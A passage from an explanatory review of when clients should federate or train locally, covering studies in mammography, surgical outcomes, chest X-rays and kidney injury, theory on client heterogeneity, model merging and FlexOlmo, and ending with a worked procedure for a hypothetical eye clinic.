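*Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* (2026) reports a similar result from three German sites that trained together without exchanging data. The models outlined regions in tissue images. The federated model scored 0.754 for overlap with the correct outlines, and the model trained on pooled data scored 0.719. The study also suggests averaging as a possible cause, without calling it definitive.

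### Film and digital mammograms

Ali, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification*, chose as clients two public mammogram collections whose images look very different. The first has 2,864 scanned film images for training and validation, 41% of them labelled malignant. The second has 16,370 digital images, 12% of them labelled malignant. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over three runs, of a standard image network that started from pretrained weights.

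| Model | Film images | Digital images | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film client alone | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Digital client alone | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Federated | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Pooled | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Each local model did little better than guessing on the other client's images. The federated model beat the other client's model by 0.42 on digital images but by only 0.10 on film. On its own images, each client's local model beat the federated model, by 0.01 for the digital client and 0.11 for the film client. A film clinic that cared only about its own patients would therefore have done better without federation. This loss is hard to see in the combined score because 85% of the test images are digital.

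The model trained on pooled data also scored 0.03 below the film client's own model on film, so part of the film client's loss comes from sharing one model. The other 0.08 comes from averaging weights instead of pooling the data. Averaging did not lower scores when the clients' data were alike. When Ali and colleagues divided a single collection between two clients at random, the federated model scored 0.75 on film and 0.97 on digital images, against 0.73 and 0.96 for ordinary training.

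Ali and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the difference in appearance, not the difference in size. Size also seems to matter in their results. The film client had only about 15% of the weight in the average. When they cut the digital collection to 2,434 images, the federated score on film rose from 0.62 to 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a pooled model trained on the same reduced data. But the federated score on digital images fell from 0.95 to 0.83, while the pooled model's score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. This run is hard to interpret because they removed only benign images, which changed the class balance along with the size, raising the malignant share of the digital collection from 12% to 78%.

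The default threshold of 0.5 also worked poorly on film images. The federated model found 86% of the malignant ones, but only 42% of the images it flagged were malignant, compared with 39% if it had flagged every film image.

Ali and colleagues also tried three methods designed for clients whose data differ, and none consistently helped. One of them, FedBN (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), keeps each client's normalisation layers local. It had done well when Huang and colleagues tried it on images, but here it scored only 0.53 on film. On digital images, it averaged 0.75 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.21, so training was probably unstable and the result is weak evidence against the method.

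### Two hospitals that keep different records

Clients can also differ in what their records contain. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (Ren, Park and colleagues, 2025) used data from 79,850 operations in Gainesville, Florida, and 28,636 in Jacksonville, at hospitals in the same university health system. The models predicted nine complications and were tested on the most recent 30% of operations. The table gives AUROC for a stay of more than 48 hours in intensive care, predicted from information available before surgery.

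| Model | Gainesville patients | Jacksonville patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gainesville alone | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Jacksonville alone | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Federated | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Pooled | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The federated row is for SCAFFOLD, a variant of federated averaging that corrects for client drift, but plain federated averaging scored the same. The federated model did well at both hospitals, whereas each local model lost 0.08 to 0.10 at the other hospital. Compared with the local model at its own hospital, the federated model scored the same in Gainesville and 0.02 lower in Jacksonville.

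The pattern was similar for the other eight complications. In Gainesville, the federated model was always within 0.01 of the local one. In Jacksonville, it ranged from 0.01 worse to 0.03 better. It had a larger advantage over the model trained at the other hospital, especially in Gainesville, where it beat Jacksonville's model by 0.04 to 0.12. Federation was therefore mainly useful for producing one model that works at both hospitals.

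Ren and colleagues traced part of the drop in Jacksonville to missing codes for the main surgical procedure. The code is a strong predictor of a long stay, and it was missing from 36% of the training records in Jacksonville, compared with 5% in Gainesville. Among the patients whose predictions the federated model corrected, it was missing for 38% to 53%. That is only somewhat above Jacksonville's usual rate, so missing codes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Adding measurements taken during surgery also helped without federation, raising the Gainesville model's score in Jacksonville from 0.82 to 0.87.

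As with the film client, dataset size affected the result. Jacksonville held 26% of the training data. When Ren and colleagues cut Gainesville's data to match, the federated score for intensive care in Jacksonville rose from 0.87 to 0.89, equal to its local model's score, but performance in Gainesville fell markedly. They advise against this balancing and suggest fine-tuning the federated model at each hospital instead, though they did not test that.

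### Separating the amount of data from its variety

The December 2023 study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues is older, but it still best separates the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data. It used about 610,000 chest X-rays from five public collections. Each experiment trained a federated model on four collections and tested it on the fifth, which served as the unseen client.

In the matched version, the federated model trained on 60,000 images, 15,000 from each of the four clients, and each local model trained on 60,000 images from a single collection. The Vietnamese collection has only 15,000 training images, so its local models are not in the table. The scores are a convolutional network's AUROC on the unseen collection, averaged over six findings and "no abnormality".

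| Unseen collection | Local models, lowest to highest | Federated model |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.846–0.869 | 0.870 |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 0.707–0.740 | 0.739 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.730–0.765 | 0.745 |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.745–0.769 | 0.766 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.804–0.824 | 0.828 |

The study repeated the experiment with a vision transformer, another common type of image network. Across both networks, the federated model scored higher in 26 of the 32 matched comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in five. Variety therefore helps even when the amount of data is fixed, but the effect is small. For the convolutional network, the federated model beat the average local model by 0.001 to 0.016, depending on the unseen collection.

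A model trained on one good source can match or beat the federated model. The clearest case is the model trained on MIMIC-CXR alone, which scored 0.765 on CheXpert against 0.745 for the federated model. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues point out that the same software labeled both collections, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because MIMIC-CXR was also the best single source for the Vietnamese and Spanish collections, which have other kinds of labels. Its fairly even mix of front-to-back and back-to-front images (58% and 42%) may be one reason, but they did not test this. A hospital rarely knows in advance which single source would suit it best, and federated training came close to the best one without requiring that choice.

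With the full collections, the federated model beat every local model on every unseen collection, for both types of network. This comparison again mixes the two effects. When the Vietnamese collection was unseen, for instance, the federated model trained on about 474,000 images and the local model with the most data trained on about 170,000.

On the clients' own data, the gain depended mostly on the size of each client's collection. These are the AUROCs for the convolutional network with the full collections, now with all five as clients.

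| Client | Training images | Local | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 15,000 | 0.887 | 0.944 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 86,524 | 0.774 | 0.797 |
| PadChest | 88,480 | 0.883 | 0.893 |
| CheXpert | 128,356 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 170,153 | 0.828 | 0.827 |

The averages hide some losses. For pneumonia on CheXpert, federated training lowered AUROC from 0.764 to 0.738.

Later studies also found that small clients gain most on their own data. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, compared local and federated models at 21 Brazilian hospitals and found substantial gains mainly at those with fewer than 500 patients. Averaged over the hospitals, AUROC rose by 0.06 for a neural network but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, which has far fewer weights to fit. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration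 for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* (2025) measured angles of the lower spine on X-rays. For one angle, federated training cut the mean error from 16.5° to 6.9° at a hospital with few images, and from 5.9° to 5.1° at one with many.

Gains can also be small across a whole study. In *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (2026), the best federated method beat the sites' own models by 0.008 to 0.019 AUROC on four prediction tasks.

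### What these designs cannot show

None of the five main studies meets all three requirements for a fair check.

| Study | Training clients | Unseen clients | Local and federated models trained on equal amounts | Pooled model on the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sommers and colleagues | 2 | None | No | No |
| Trottet and colleagues | 30 | 18 | No | Yes |
| Ali and colleagues | 2 | None | No | Yes |
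| Ren and colleagues | 2 | None | No | Yes |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | 4 | 1 at a time | Yes | No |

Three of them have only two clients, which is too few to test on an unseen one, because holding one out would leave a single client and nothing to average. Even the X-ray study has only five unseen collections, too few to estimate how the gain varies across hospitals. It also lacks a pooled model, so we cannot tell how much accuracy was lost by averaging. Outside testing is rare in the wider literature too. Shi, Li and Cai (2026), in *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, reviewed 68 studies and found that 12 had tested on an outside institution or dataset.

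Only six of those 68 trained across real, separate sites. Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, propose a scale from 0 to 5 for how real a federation is. At level 1, researchers split one dataset into artificial clients. At level 2, they gather data from several sites in one place and treat each site as a client. At level 3, the institutions keep their data and share only model updates, with much of the work done by hand. On this scale, the myeloma study would be at level 3 and the other four in the table at level 2. Definitions of a real federation vary, though. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (2026), a systematic review, counts a study as real if its clients are independent institutions or clinically distinct sites, so it might classify the Florida study as real.

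A simulation is good evidence about accuracy, since averaging on one computer gives the same weights as averaging over a network. But it can skip the work of reconciling separate records, which affects accuracy. In the myeloma study, the VA did not collect patients' preferred language or require insurance, and Boston had no accessible data on income or neighbourhood deprivation. Sommers and colleagues had to leave out all four variables, which may be one reason no model scored above 0.70.

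A model's performance can also drop at another site because the labelling rule differs, as well as because the patients or images do. Radiologists labelled the Vietnamese X-rays by hand, software extracted the labels of the three American collections from written reports, and the Spanish collection combines the two methods. In the mammography study, "malignant" in the digital collection means that a radiologist gave the image a suspicion score of 4 or more, not that cancer was confirmed. Where the rules differ, some of the error at the other site would remain no matter how well the model had learned the signs of disease. In the clinics in Tanzania and Rwanda, by contrast, one decision-support tool produced all the diagnoses, both in the training clinics and in the outside ones, so the labels followed the same rules everywhere. The models therefore probably transferred more easily than they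 would between hospitals where doctors make the diagnoses themselves.

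## Choosing between training alone, federating and other sources of features

Whether a client should train alone depends mostly on where the model will be used. If a hospital will use its network only on its own future scans, accuracy on its own data is the right measure, and a local model may be the best choice. If other hospitals will use the network too, it may need features that one hospital's data do not contain.

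### When the model will meet only the client's own data

For this case, Chen and colleagues proved in 2021 how the better method depends on the amount of data and on how much the clients differ. Let $m$ be the number of clients and $N$ the number of examples they hold in total. Let $w_i^*$ be the weights that client $i$ would reach with unlimited data of its own, and $n_i$ its number of examples. The differences between clients are then

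$$R^2=\min_{w}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{n_i}{N}\,\|w_i^*-w\|^2$$

which is the average squared distance between the clients' ideal weights and the single point closest to them all.

The theorem bounds a client's excess loss, which is its loss on new data from its own distribution minus the loss of its ideal model. The excess loss is at most of order $m/N$ with local training and at most of order $1/N+R^2$ with federated averaging. A local model learns from about $N/m$ examples, while the global model learns from all $N$ but has to serve every client, which adds an error of order $R^2$ that more data cannot remove. Federated averaging has the better guarantee when $R^2$ is well below $m/N$, and local training has the better guarantee when it is well above. Chen and colleagues also prove that, if the clients hold similar amounts of data, no method can guarantee an excess loss of smaller order than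 the better of these two.

Estimating an average shows where the terms come from. Suppose each of 20 clients holds $n$ numbers that scatter around its own true mean with a standard deviation of 1, and wants to estimate that mean. The average of its own numbers has an expected squared error of $1/n = m/N$. The average of all clients' numbers has an expected squared error of $1/N$ from chance, plus $R^2$, where $R$ is the distance between this client's true mean and the overall one. In the table below, $R$ is typically 0.05, so $R^2$ is 0.0025.

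| Examples per client | Threshold for $R^2$ ($m/N$) | Error of local estimate | Error of global estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |

The clients do about three times better with the global estimate than alone when each has 100 numbers, but 25 times better alone when each has 10,000, even though they differ from one another by exactly the same amount in both cases.

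A client could also mix the two estimates. In this example, the best mixture can reduce the better estimate's error by about half, but only when $R^2$ is near the threshold. The theorem ignores constant factors like this one. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that one of the two basic methods is always good enough in practice.

The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction and so has a single lowest point. Neural networks do not have such a loss. Swapping two filters in a network, together with their outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the predictions, so a client has no single $w_i^*$ and $R^2$ has no clear value. A client with a network therefore cannot use the theorem to find its threshold, but it can still expect the balance to shift towards local training as its own dataset grows or as the other clients become less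 like it.

Chen and colleagues suggest training both models, comparing their errors on test data and using the better one, which avoids estimating $R$. This requires labelled test data. When a model's quality is hard to measure, the client would have to estimate $R$, a problem Chen and colleagues leave open. The fine-tuned global model is also worth including as a third candidate.

These results don't apply to other distributions, because the theorem's excess loss is measured only on new data from the client's own distribution. In the example with 10,000 numbers per client, a local estimate has an error of 0.0001 for its own client's mean and about 0.005 for another client's. The global estimate has an error of 0.0025 for both, which is 25 times the local estimate's error for its own client but about half its error for another client.

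### The case for a local model, and a test of it

*Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent move by many health systems towards training models on their own records. Supporters argue that a hospital's patients, staff habits and outcomes are linked in ways particular to it, so a model that learned those links should predict best there, and data from other hospitals would dilute them. Hospitals can also now retrain models inside their electronic record systems, and ransomware attacks have made them warier of sharing data. In terms of the theorem, supporters of local models believe that $R^2$ is large. The usual objection is that one hospital has too few patients, or too narrow a range of them, which makes $m/N$ large as well.

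Cao and colleagues tested the argument on acute kidney injury after heart surgery. They trained on 43,926 operations performed at 23 US hospitals up to February 2020, and tested on later operations at the hospitals in the network. This should favour local models, since each is tested on patients from the hospital it was trained on. They also kept four hospitals out of training.

The models were gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, not neural networks. The study's "federated weighted averaging" averages the predictions of all the hospitals' separate models, giving more weight to hospitals with more cases. It doesn't average model weights or use repeated rounds, so the study is evidence about learning from other hospitals in general, not about FedAvg. The table gives AUROC.

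| Model | Any injury, later patients | Severe injury, later patients | Any injury, four new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital's own | 0.770 | 0.821 | not tested |
| Weighted average of predictions | 0.841 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| Stacking (described below) | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.865 |
| Pooled | 0.856 | 0.911 | 0.882 |

The gap of 0.07 between the first two rows may be too large. The scores pool patients from all hospitals, so the first row seems to rank patients using predictions from many different models. A predicted risk of 30% from one model may not mean the same as 30% from another, which would lower the pooled score even if each model ranked its own hospital's patients well.

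The comparison within each hospital avoids this problem, and the local models did badly there too. A hospital's own model was not the best choice at any of the 23 hospitals, whatever the severity of injury. Five hospitals had too few cases to train a model for the most common outcome, but the pooled model scored above 0.80 at four of them. If the hospitals could not pool data and had to choose between their own model and stacking, their own would be better at one hospital for any injury and at four or five for the more severe grades. These were generally the largest hospitals, and the differences were small.

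This is good evidence against assuming that a local model fits local patients best. But the hospitals were fairly alike, since they all performed the same kind of surgery and belonged to a network that records data in a common format. The most important input was the first blood creatinine level after surgery, a marker of kidney function that probably means much the same everywhere. Each hospital had only about 1,900 training cases on average, for 426 inputs, and Cao and colleagues accept that the result may not hold where a hospital can collect far more cases. It may also fail where clients differ more, as in the mammography study, where the clinic with film images did best when it trained alone.

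Cao and colleagues repeated the training on random subsets of hospitals, 100 times for each subset size. Four hospitals were enough to get about half of the improvement seen in going from one hospital to 23.

### Starting from a pretrained network

A client whose own data lack some features can get them from a network that someone else trained on a large public dataset. *Initialization Matters* (Jhunjhunwala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) explains why starting from such a network helps federated averaging so much when clients have different class mixes. The paper uses the two-layer network from the earlier sections, with one signal $\mu$ that all clients share.

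They call a filter *aligned* if its initial response to the signal has the right sign. An aligned filter whose output counts towards the label +1 responds to $\mu$, which appears in examples labelled +1, and training strengthens that response. If the filter is misaligned, it responds to $-\mu$, which appears in examples labelled −1. Training on those examples moves it towards $\mu$ until it stops responding to them. After that, only examples labelled +1 can move it further towards $\mu$.

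This goes wrong when clients have only one label each. A client with only −1 examples corrects the misaligned filter, but the filter then learns no more of the signal from that client. At a client with only +1 examples, the signal never activates the misaligned filter, so it learns only that client's noise. In a round of $\tau$ local steps, an aligned filter's signal grows in proportion to $\tau$ and a misaligned filter's in proportion to $1+h(\tau-1)$, where $h$ is the share of all examples that carry the rarer label at their client. This share ranges from 0 (one label per client) to ½ (both labels equally common at every client). With $\tau=100$ and $h=0$, these factors are 100 and 1. Memorised noise grows in proportion to $\tau$ in both kinds of filter.

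If a share $a$ of the filters is aligned, the bound on the test error contains the signal multiplied by

$$a+(1-a)\Big(h+\frac{1-h}{\tau}\Big)$$

A random start aligns about half the filters, so with one label per client and 100 local steps the factor is about 0.5. If a pretrained start aligns 90% of them, the factor is 0.9. The exponent in the bound depends on the square of the factor, so it falls to a quarter of its full value with the random start and to about four fifths with the pretrained start. With one local step per round the factor is 1 for any start, so in this model the harm comes from long local training on skewed labels. Bao and colleagues found that local steps helped, but they gave each client equal shares of both labels.

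Jhunjhunwala and colleagues prove that pretraining for long enough on a similar signal aligns every filter. They also trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 from both kinds of initialization, and the table gives the test accuracy.

| Start | Federated, strong label skew | Federated, similar clients | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Pretrained | 77.3% | 79.7% | 81.7% |

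Pretraining added almost 14 points under strong skew but only 2 in pooled training. This fits the theory that pretraining matters most when clients differ.

To test the explanation, they counted a filter in a deeper network as misaligned if its output changed sign on most inputs between the start and end of training. On CIFAR-10, 25.5% of filters were misaligned after a random start and 12.6% after pretraining. On a harder set of photographs, the figures were 35.7% and 15.0%. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, because a pretrained network may change less during training, and its filters' outputs would then keep their signs whether or not the filters had found the right signal.

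These experiments compare federated models with each other, so they do not show how well a pretrained local model works at other clients. The mammography study suggests that pretraining may not be enough, because its local models started from pretrained weights and still transferred badly. Starting from pretrained weights takes a client almost no extra effort if a suitable network is available, so it is worth trying first, but how well it works depends on how much the pretraining images resemble the task's images.

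### Combining finished models once

Clients can also finish training alone and then combine the results in a single exchange, which is called *one-shot federated learning*. This suits institutions that cannot coordinate dozens of rounds. The simplest version averages the finished weights, and Bao and colleagues proved that this can be enough on their artificial data.

A common variant for fine-tuned models is *task arithmetic*. Each client starts from the same pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and trains to its own weights $\theta_t$. The server adds up the changes, scaled by a number $\lambda$:

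$$\theta_0+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\theta_t-\theta_0)$$

With $T$ clients and $\lambda=1/T$, this is the plain average. Tao, Mason and colleagues (2024) point out in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning* that the method is one round of federated averaging, where $\lambda$ sets the server's step size.

The value of $\lambda$ matters in the earlier two-client example with the rule $y=2|x|+0.3$. If the slopes and offset start at zero, each client learns one of the two slopes, and both learn the offset 0.3. Plain averaging halves both slopes but keeps the offset at 0.3. With $\lambda=1$ the server adds the clients' changes, which gives the correct slopes because each client changed only one, but doubles the offset to 0.6. Adding therefore suits changes that only one client made, and averaging suits changes that all clients made.

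Tao and colleagues use existing theory for convex losses to show that, with a single round, two parts of the error remain however long the clients train. They are of order $HB^2$ and $(H\zeta^2B^4)^{1/3}$, where $H$ limits how quickly the gradients change, $B$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best shared model, and $\zeta$ measures how much the clients' gradients disagree at that model. With ten rounds, the first part would be ten times smaller. Halving $B$ divides the first part by 4 and the second by about 2.5, so starting from good pretrained weights helps here too.

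In one experiment, eight copies of the pretrained network CLIP were each fine-tuned on a different image dataset, including cars, traffic signs and satellite photographs, and then merged. When the training runs used different step sizes and lengths, the merged model kept on average 67% of each model's accuracy on its own dataset, and only 41% on traffic signs. When all eight runs used the same settings, it kept 77% on average. Matching the settings gave the better result in 92% of the 247 possible combinations of two or more models. Clients that plan to merge their models should therefore agree on training settings beforehand. When the settings differed, taking the median of the models' changes to each weight raised the average from 67% to 75%, as did limiting the size of any one client's change.

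Merging fails when the models have moved too far from their common start. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (*Train Separately, Merge Together*, 2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, code, tool use and safety, then averaged them. The original model scored 31.3 overall on their tests. The merged model scored 36.9 when the copies had only short specialised training, but 6.5 when they had first trained on large specialised collections.

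Clients can avoid averaging weights by keeping every model and combining the predictions, which also works for decision trees or networks of different designs. To solve the coverage problem, a second model can learn how to combine the first models' outputs, a method called *stacking*. In the two-client example, adding the two predictions and subtracting 0.3 gives exactly the right rule. Averaging the predictions does not solve the problem, since it gives the same halved slopes in that example as averaging the weights.

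For stacking in the study by Cao and colleagues, each hospital trains a model on part of its data and sends it to a server, which sends all the models to every hospital. Each hospital then runs them on patients it had set aside and returns the predictions and true outcomes, which the server uses to train the second model. This reveals each hospital's model to the others and each set-aside patient's outcome to the server. Every new patient also has to be run through all the models. Even so, stacking did slightly worse than a weighted average of predictions for any injury and slightly better for severe injury. Cao and colleagues think it would be more useful where hospitals differ more.

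Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Federated Learning Methods*, review other ways to merge clients' models in one exchange. In some, the server trains a single model to copy the outputs of all the clients' models, often on a public dataset. In others, the server trains the model on artificial examples that resemble the clients' data. These methods let clients use different networks but need extra data or much more computation. Liu and colleagues conclude that one-shot methods still do worse than ordinary federated learning when clients differ.

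### Exchanging summary statistics

For linear models, clients can get exactly the pooled result in one exchange. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression*, shows how for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\sigma$ on large weights. Client $k$ puts its inputs into a matrix $A_k$, with one example per row, and its answers into a list $b_k$. It sends the server two summaries:

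$$G_k=A_k^\top A_k,\qquad h_k=A_k^\top b_k$$

The server adds up the summaries and solves

$$w=\Big(\sum_k G_k+\sigma I\Big)^{-1}\sum_k h_k$$

These are the weights that pooled training would give, however the examples are divided among clients, because both summaries are sums over examples.

Suppose there is one input feature and almost no penalty. Client A has two examples with input 1 and answers 2 and 4, so its $G$ is 2, its $h$ is 6 and its best weight is 3. Client B has one example with input 3 and answer 3, so its $G$ and $h$ are both 9 and its best weight is 1. The pooled weight is (6 + 9)/(2 + 9), or about 1.36, whereas averaging the two weights by number of examples would give 2.33. The server receives $G$, which measures how steeply each client's loss rises away from its best weight, so the method has no client drift.

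This method does not work for a network that clients train from end to end. But clients can all freeze the same pretrained network and use the method to fit only the final layer, with the network's last features as inputs. The frozen features limit how good the result can be. The result is also a single compromise for all clients, so the error of $R^2$ in the theorem remains.

With $d$ features, each client uploads $d(d+1)/2+d$ numbers, or about 132,000 for 512 features. Over 100 rounds, federated averaging on the same final layer would upload only 51,200 numbers per client, but it also requires a download in each round. Counting traffic in both directions, the single exchange transfers less data if averaging would take more than about 130 rounds. Alsulaimawi measured traffic reductions of up to 38-fold, but only on synthetic data.

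Like the class sums in FedGRC, the summaries can reveal individual records when a client has very few. A client can hide its records by adding random noise to the summaries before sending them. Because it sends them only once, it needs less noise than a client that sends updates over many rounds. Even so, at a moderate privacy setting ($\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=10^{-5}$), each entry gets noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8, while a single example can change an entry by at most 1. This noise distorts the summaries far more for a client with fifty examples than for one with thousands. Alsulaimawi advises against the basic method at stricter settings ($\varepsilon$ below 0.5), where the noise can make the server's calculation unstable.

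### Language models built from separately trained parts

Clients that adapt a language model usually start from a strong general model, so they already have many useful features. The evidence on whether they should federate is mixed. *A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which locally fine-tuned models scored up to 7% worse than federated ones on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

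Many clients train only an *adapter*, a set of small matrices added to a frozen model, and in federated fine-tuning the server averages the adapters. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) describes an experiment with eight clients that each had a different language task. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and measured how much the model's words overlapped with a reference text. Federated averaging of adapters raised the mean score from 79.67 to 82.47 with LLaMA2-7B, a model from 2023, but only from 82.75 to 82.80 with the newer Qwen2-7B. A better starting model may leave less for other clients to add, but two models are too few to establish that. In the experiments of *FedALT* (2025), several clients scored lower with averaged adapters than with adapters they trained alone, because the tasks interfered with each other.

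FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this interference by keeping each client's contribution separate. The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on public text. Models of this type contain blocks called feed-forward networks, which process each token (a word or part of one). FlexOlmo has several versions of each block, called *experts*, and a *router* that scores them for every token and combines the outputs of the highest-scoring ones.

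Each data owner trains one expert on its own text while the public expert and the rest of the model stay frozen. Because all owners train alongside the same frozen model, their experts can work together when merged. Each owner also trains one row of the router, which starts as the average representation of its documents. Merging puts the experts and router rows side by side, without any joint training. An optional last step tunes the router on public text that resembles the owners' data.

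Shi and colleagues simulated seven data owners, each with one kind of text. The table compares the public model, four copies of it that were each trained further on only one owner's text, and the combined model.

| Model | Maths | Code | News writing | Poems | MMLU | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 47.8 | 55.9 | 42.4 |
| Maths alone | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 | 28.0 | 50.6 | 41.8 |
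| Code alone | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 30.7 |
| News alone | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 26.9 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| Creative writing alone | 1.7 | 0.0 | 56.9 | 67.5 | 31.5 | 31.7 |
| Combined | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 52.4 |

Local training failed in the same way in this new setting. Each copy improved on its owner's kind of text but lost much of the public model's ability on other text. The combined model kept most of every owner's gain and did better on average than any copy.

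In a smaller test with four kinds of text, the combined model scored 47.8 on average, compared with 39.6 for averaging the separate models' weights and 43.4 for averaging their output probabilities. A model with the same structure trained on all the data reached 51.5 but used about twice the computation. With equal computation, and so half the data, it reached 46.3. Shi and colleagues did not compare FlexOlmo with federated averaging over many rounds, so the results do not show which is better.

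The combined model has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for each token, so it needs much more computation to run than the 7-billion-parameter model. *FlexMoRE* (2026) proposes smaller experts to reduce this computation. An owner can withdraw later, because deleting its expert removes everything the model learned from that owner's data. Sharing an expert still leaks a little of the data it was trained on. When Shi and colleagues gave the models the first 32 tokens of documents in the maths collection, the copy trained on maths alone reproduced 1.6% of the documents almost word for word, the combined model 0.7%, and the public model, which was not trained on them, 0.1%.

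Morrison and colleagues extended the idea in 2026 to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems step by step. Keeping the shared layers frozen worked badly there, so they let each expert's training change those layers and averaged the resulting versions at the end. The combined model scored 49.1 overall, against 50.5 for retraining one model on everything, but its chat score fell to 38.7 from the original model's 48.9. Training the router also required a sample of about 5% of the instruction data from all domains, so owners who cannot share any data would need a substitute.

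These methods suit owners with a lot of text, since each FlexOlmo expert trained on 50 billion tokens. A clinic with 2,000 images needs a method that works with much less data.

### An ordered procedure

A client can work through the options from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. List the places where the model will be used. If other sites are among them, get a few hundred labelled examples from at least one and keep them out of all training.
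2. Train a local model from the best available pretrained network, and test it at home and at the other site.
3. If the model will be used only at home, compare it with a global model and a fine-tuned one, provided that partners are available. Keep whichever does best on new data from home. A client with little data has the most to gain, as the chest X-ray study found.
4. If the model does badly elsewhere, run the five tests described earlier before federating, since wrong class proportions or a shortcut may have a cheaper remedy.
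5. If the local data lack a class or a feature, look for partners that have it. A federation of clients with the same gap will not fill it.
6. With partners, first try shared statistics on frozen pretrained features. If the result is not good enough, run federated averaging from the pretrained network. If the partners can exchange models only once, agree on the training settings and compare merged weights with combined predictions.
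7. Use the global model at other sites, and a fine-tuned copy at home only if it does better there.

A hypothetical eye clinic has trained a network to detect damage from diabetes, using 2,000 retinal photographs, half of which show such damage. It wants to use the network on its own patients and at two new branches with different cameras. Each branch has labelled 400 photographs. Four other clinics, each with another make of camera, are willing to train together but may not share images. The table gives accuracy.

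| Model | Clinic's own patients | First branch |
|---|---|---|
| Local, random start | 88% | 64% |
| Local, pretrained start | 92% | 78% |
| Final layer from shared statistics | 87% | 80% |
| Global, pretrained start | 91% | 86% |
| Global, fine-tuned at the clinic | 93% | 84% |

Starting from the pretrained network closes more than half of the gap to the best result at the branch, with almost no extra work. The clinic then runs the tests to find what causes the remaining gap. Adding more of its own photographs, reweighting, refitting the last layer and hiding camera marks each raise accuracy at the branch by at most one point. The clinic concludes that its data probably don't include some of the ways the disease looks through other cameras, which the four partners' photographs could show.

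Shared statistics raise accuracy at the branch by two points but lower it on the clinic's own patients by five, because the frozen features suit ordinary photographs better than retinas. Federated averaging starting from the pretrained network reaches 86% at the branch, 8 points better than the local model. That gain is about three times the uncertainty expected with 400 photographs. On the clinic's own patients, the fine-tuned global model is only one point more accurate than the local one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

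If the clinic served only its own patients, it could use the pretrained local model and skip the work of federating. Since it also needs a model for the branches, it joins the federation and uses the global model there. It chose that model by its score at the first branch, which makes that score slightly too favourable, so it runs a final test on the second branch's photographs. The global model gets 85% of them right.
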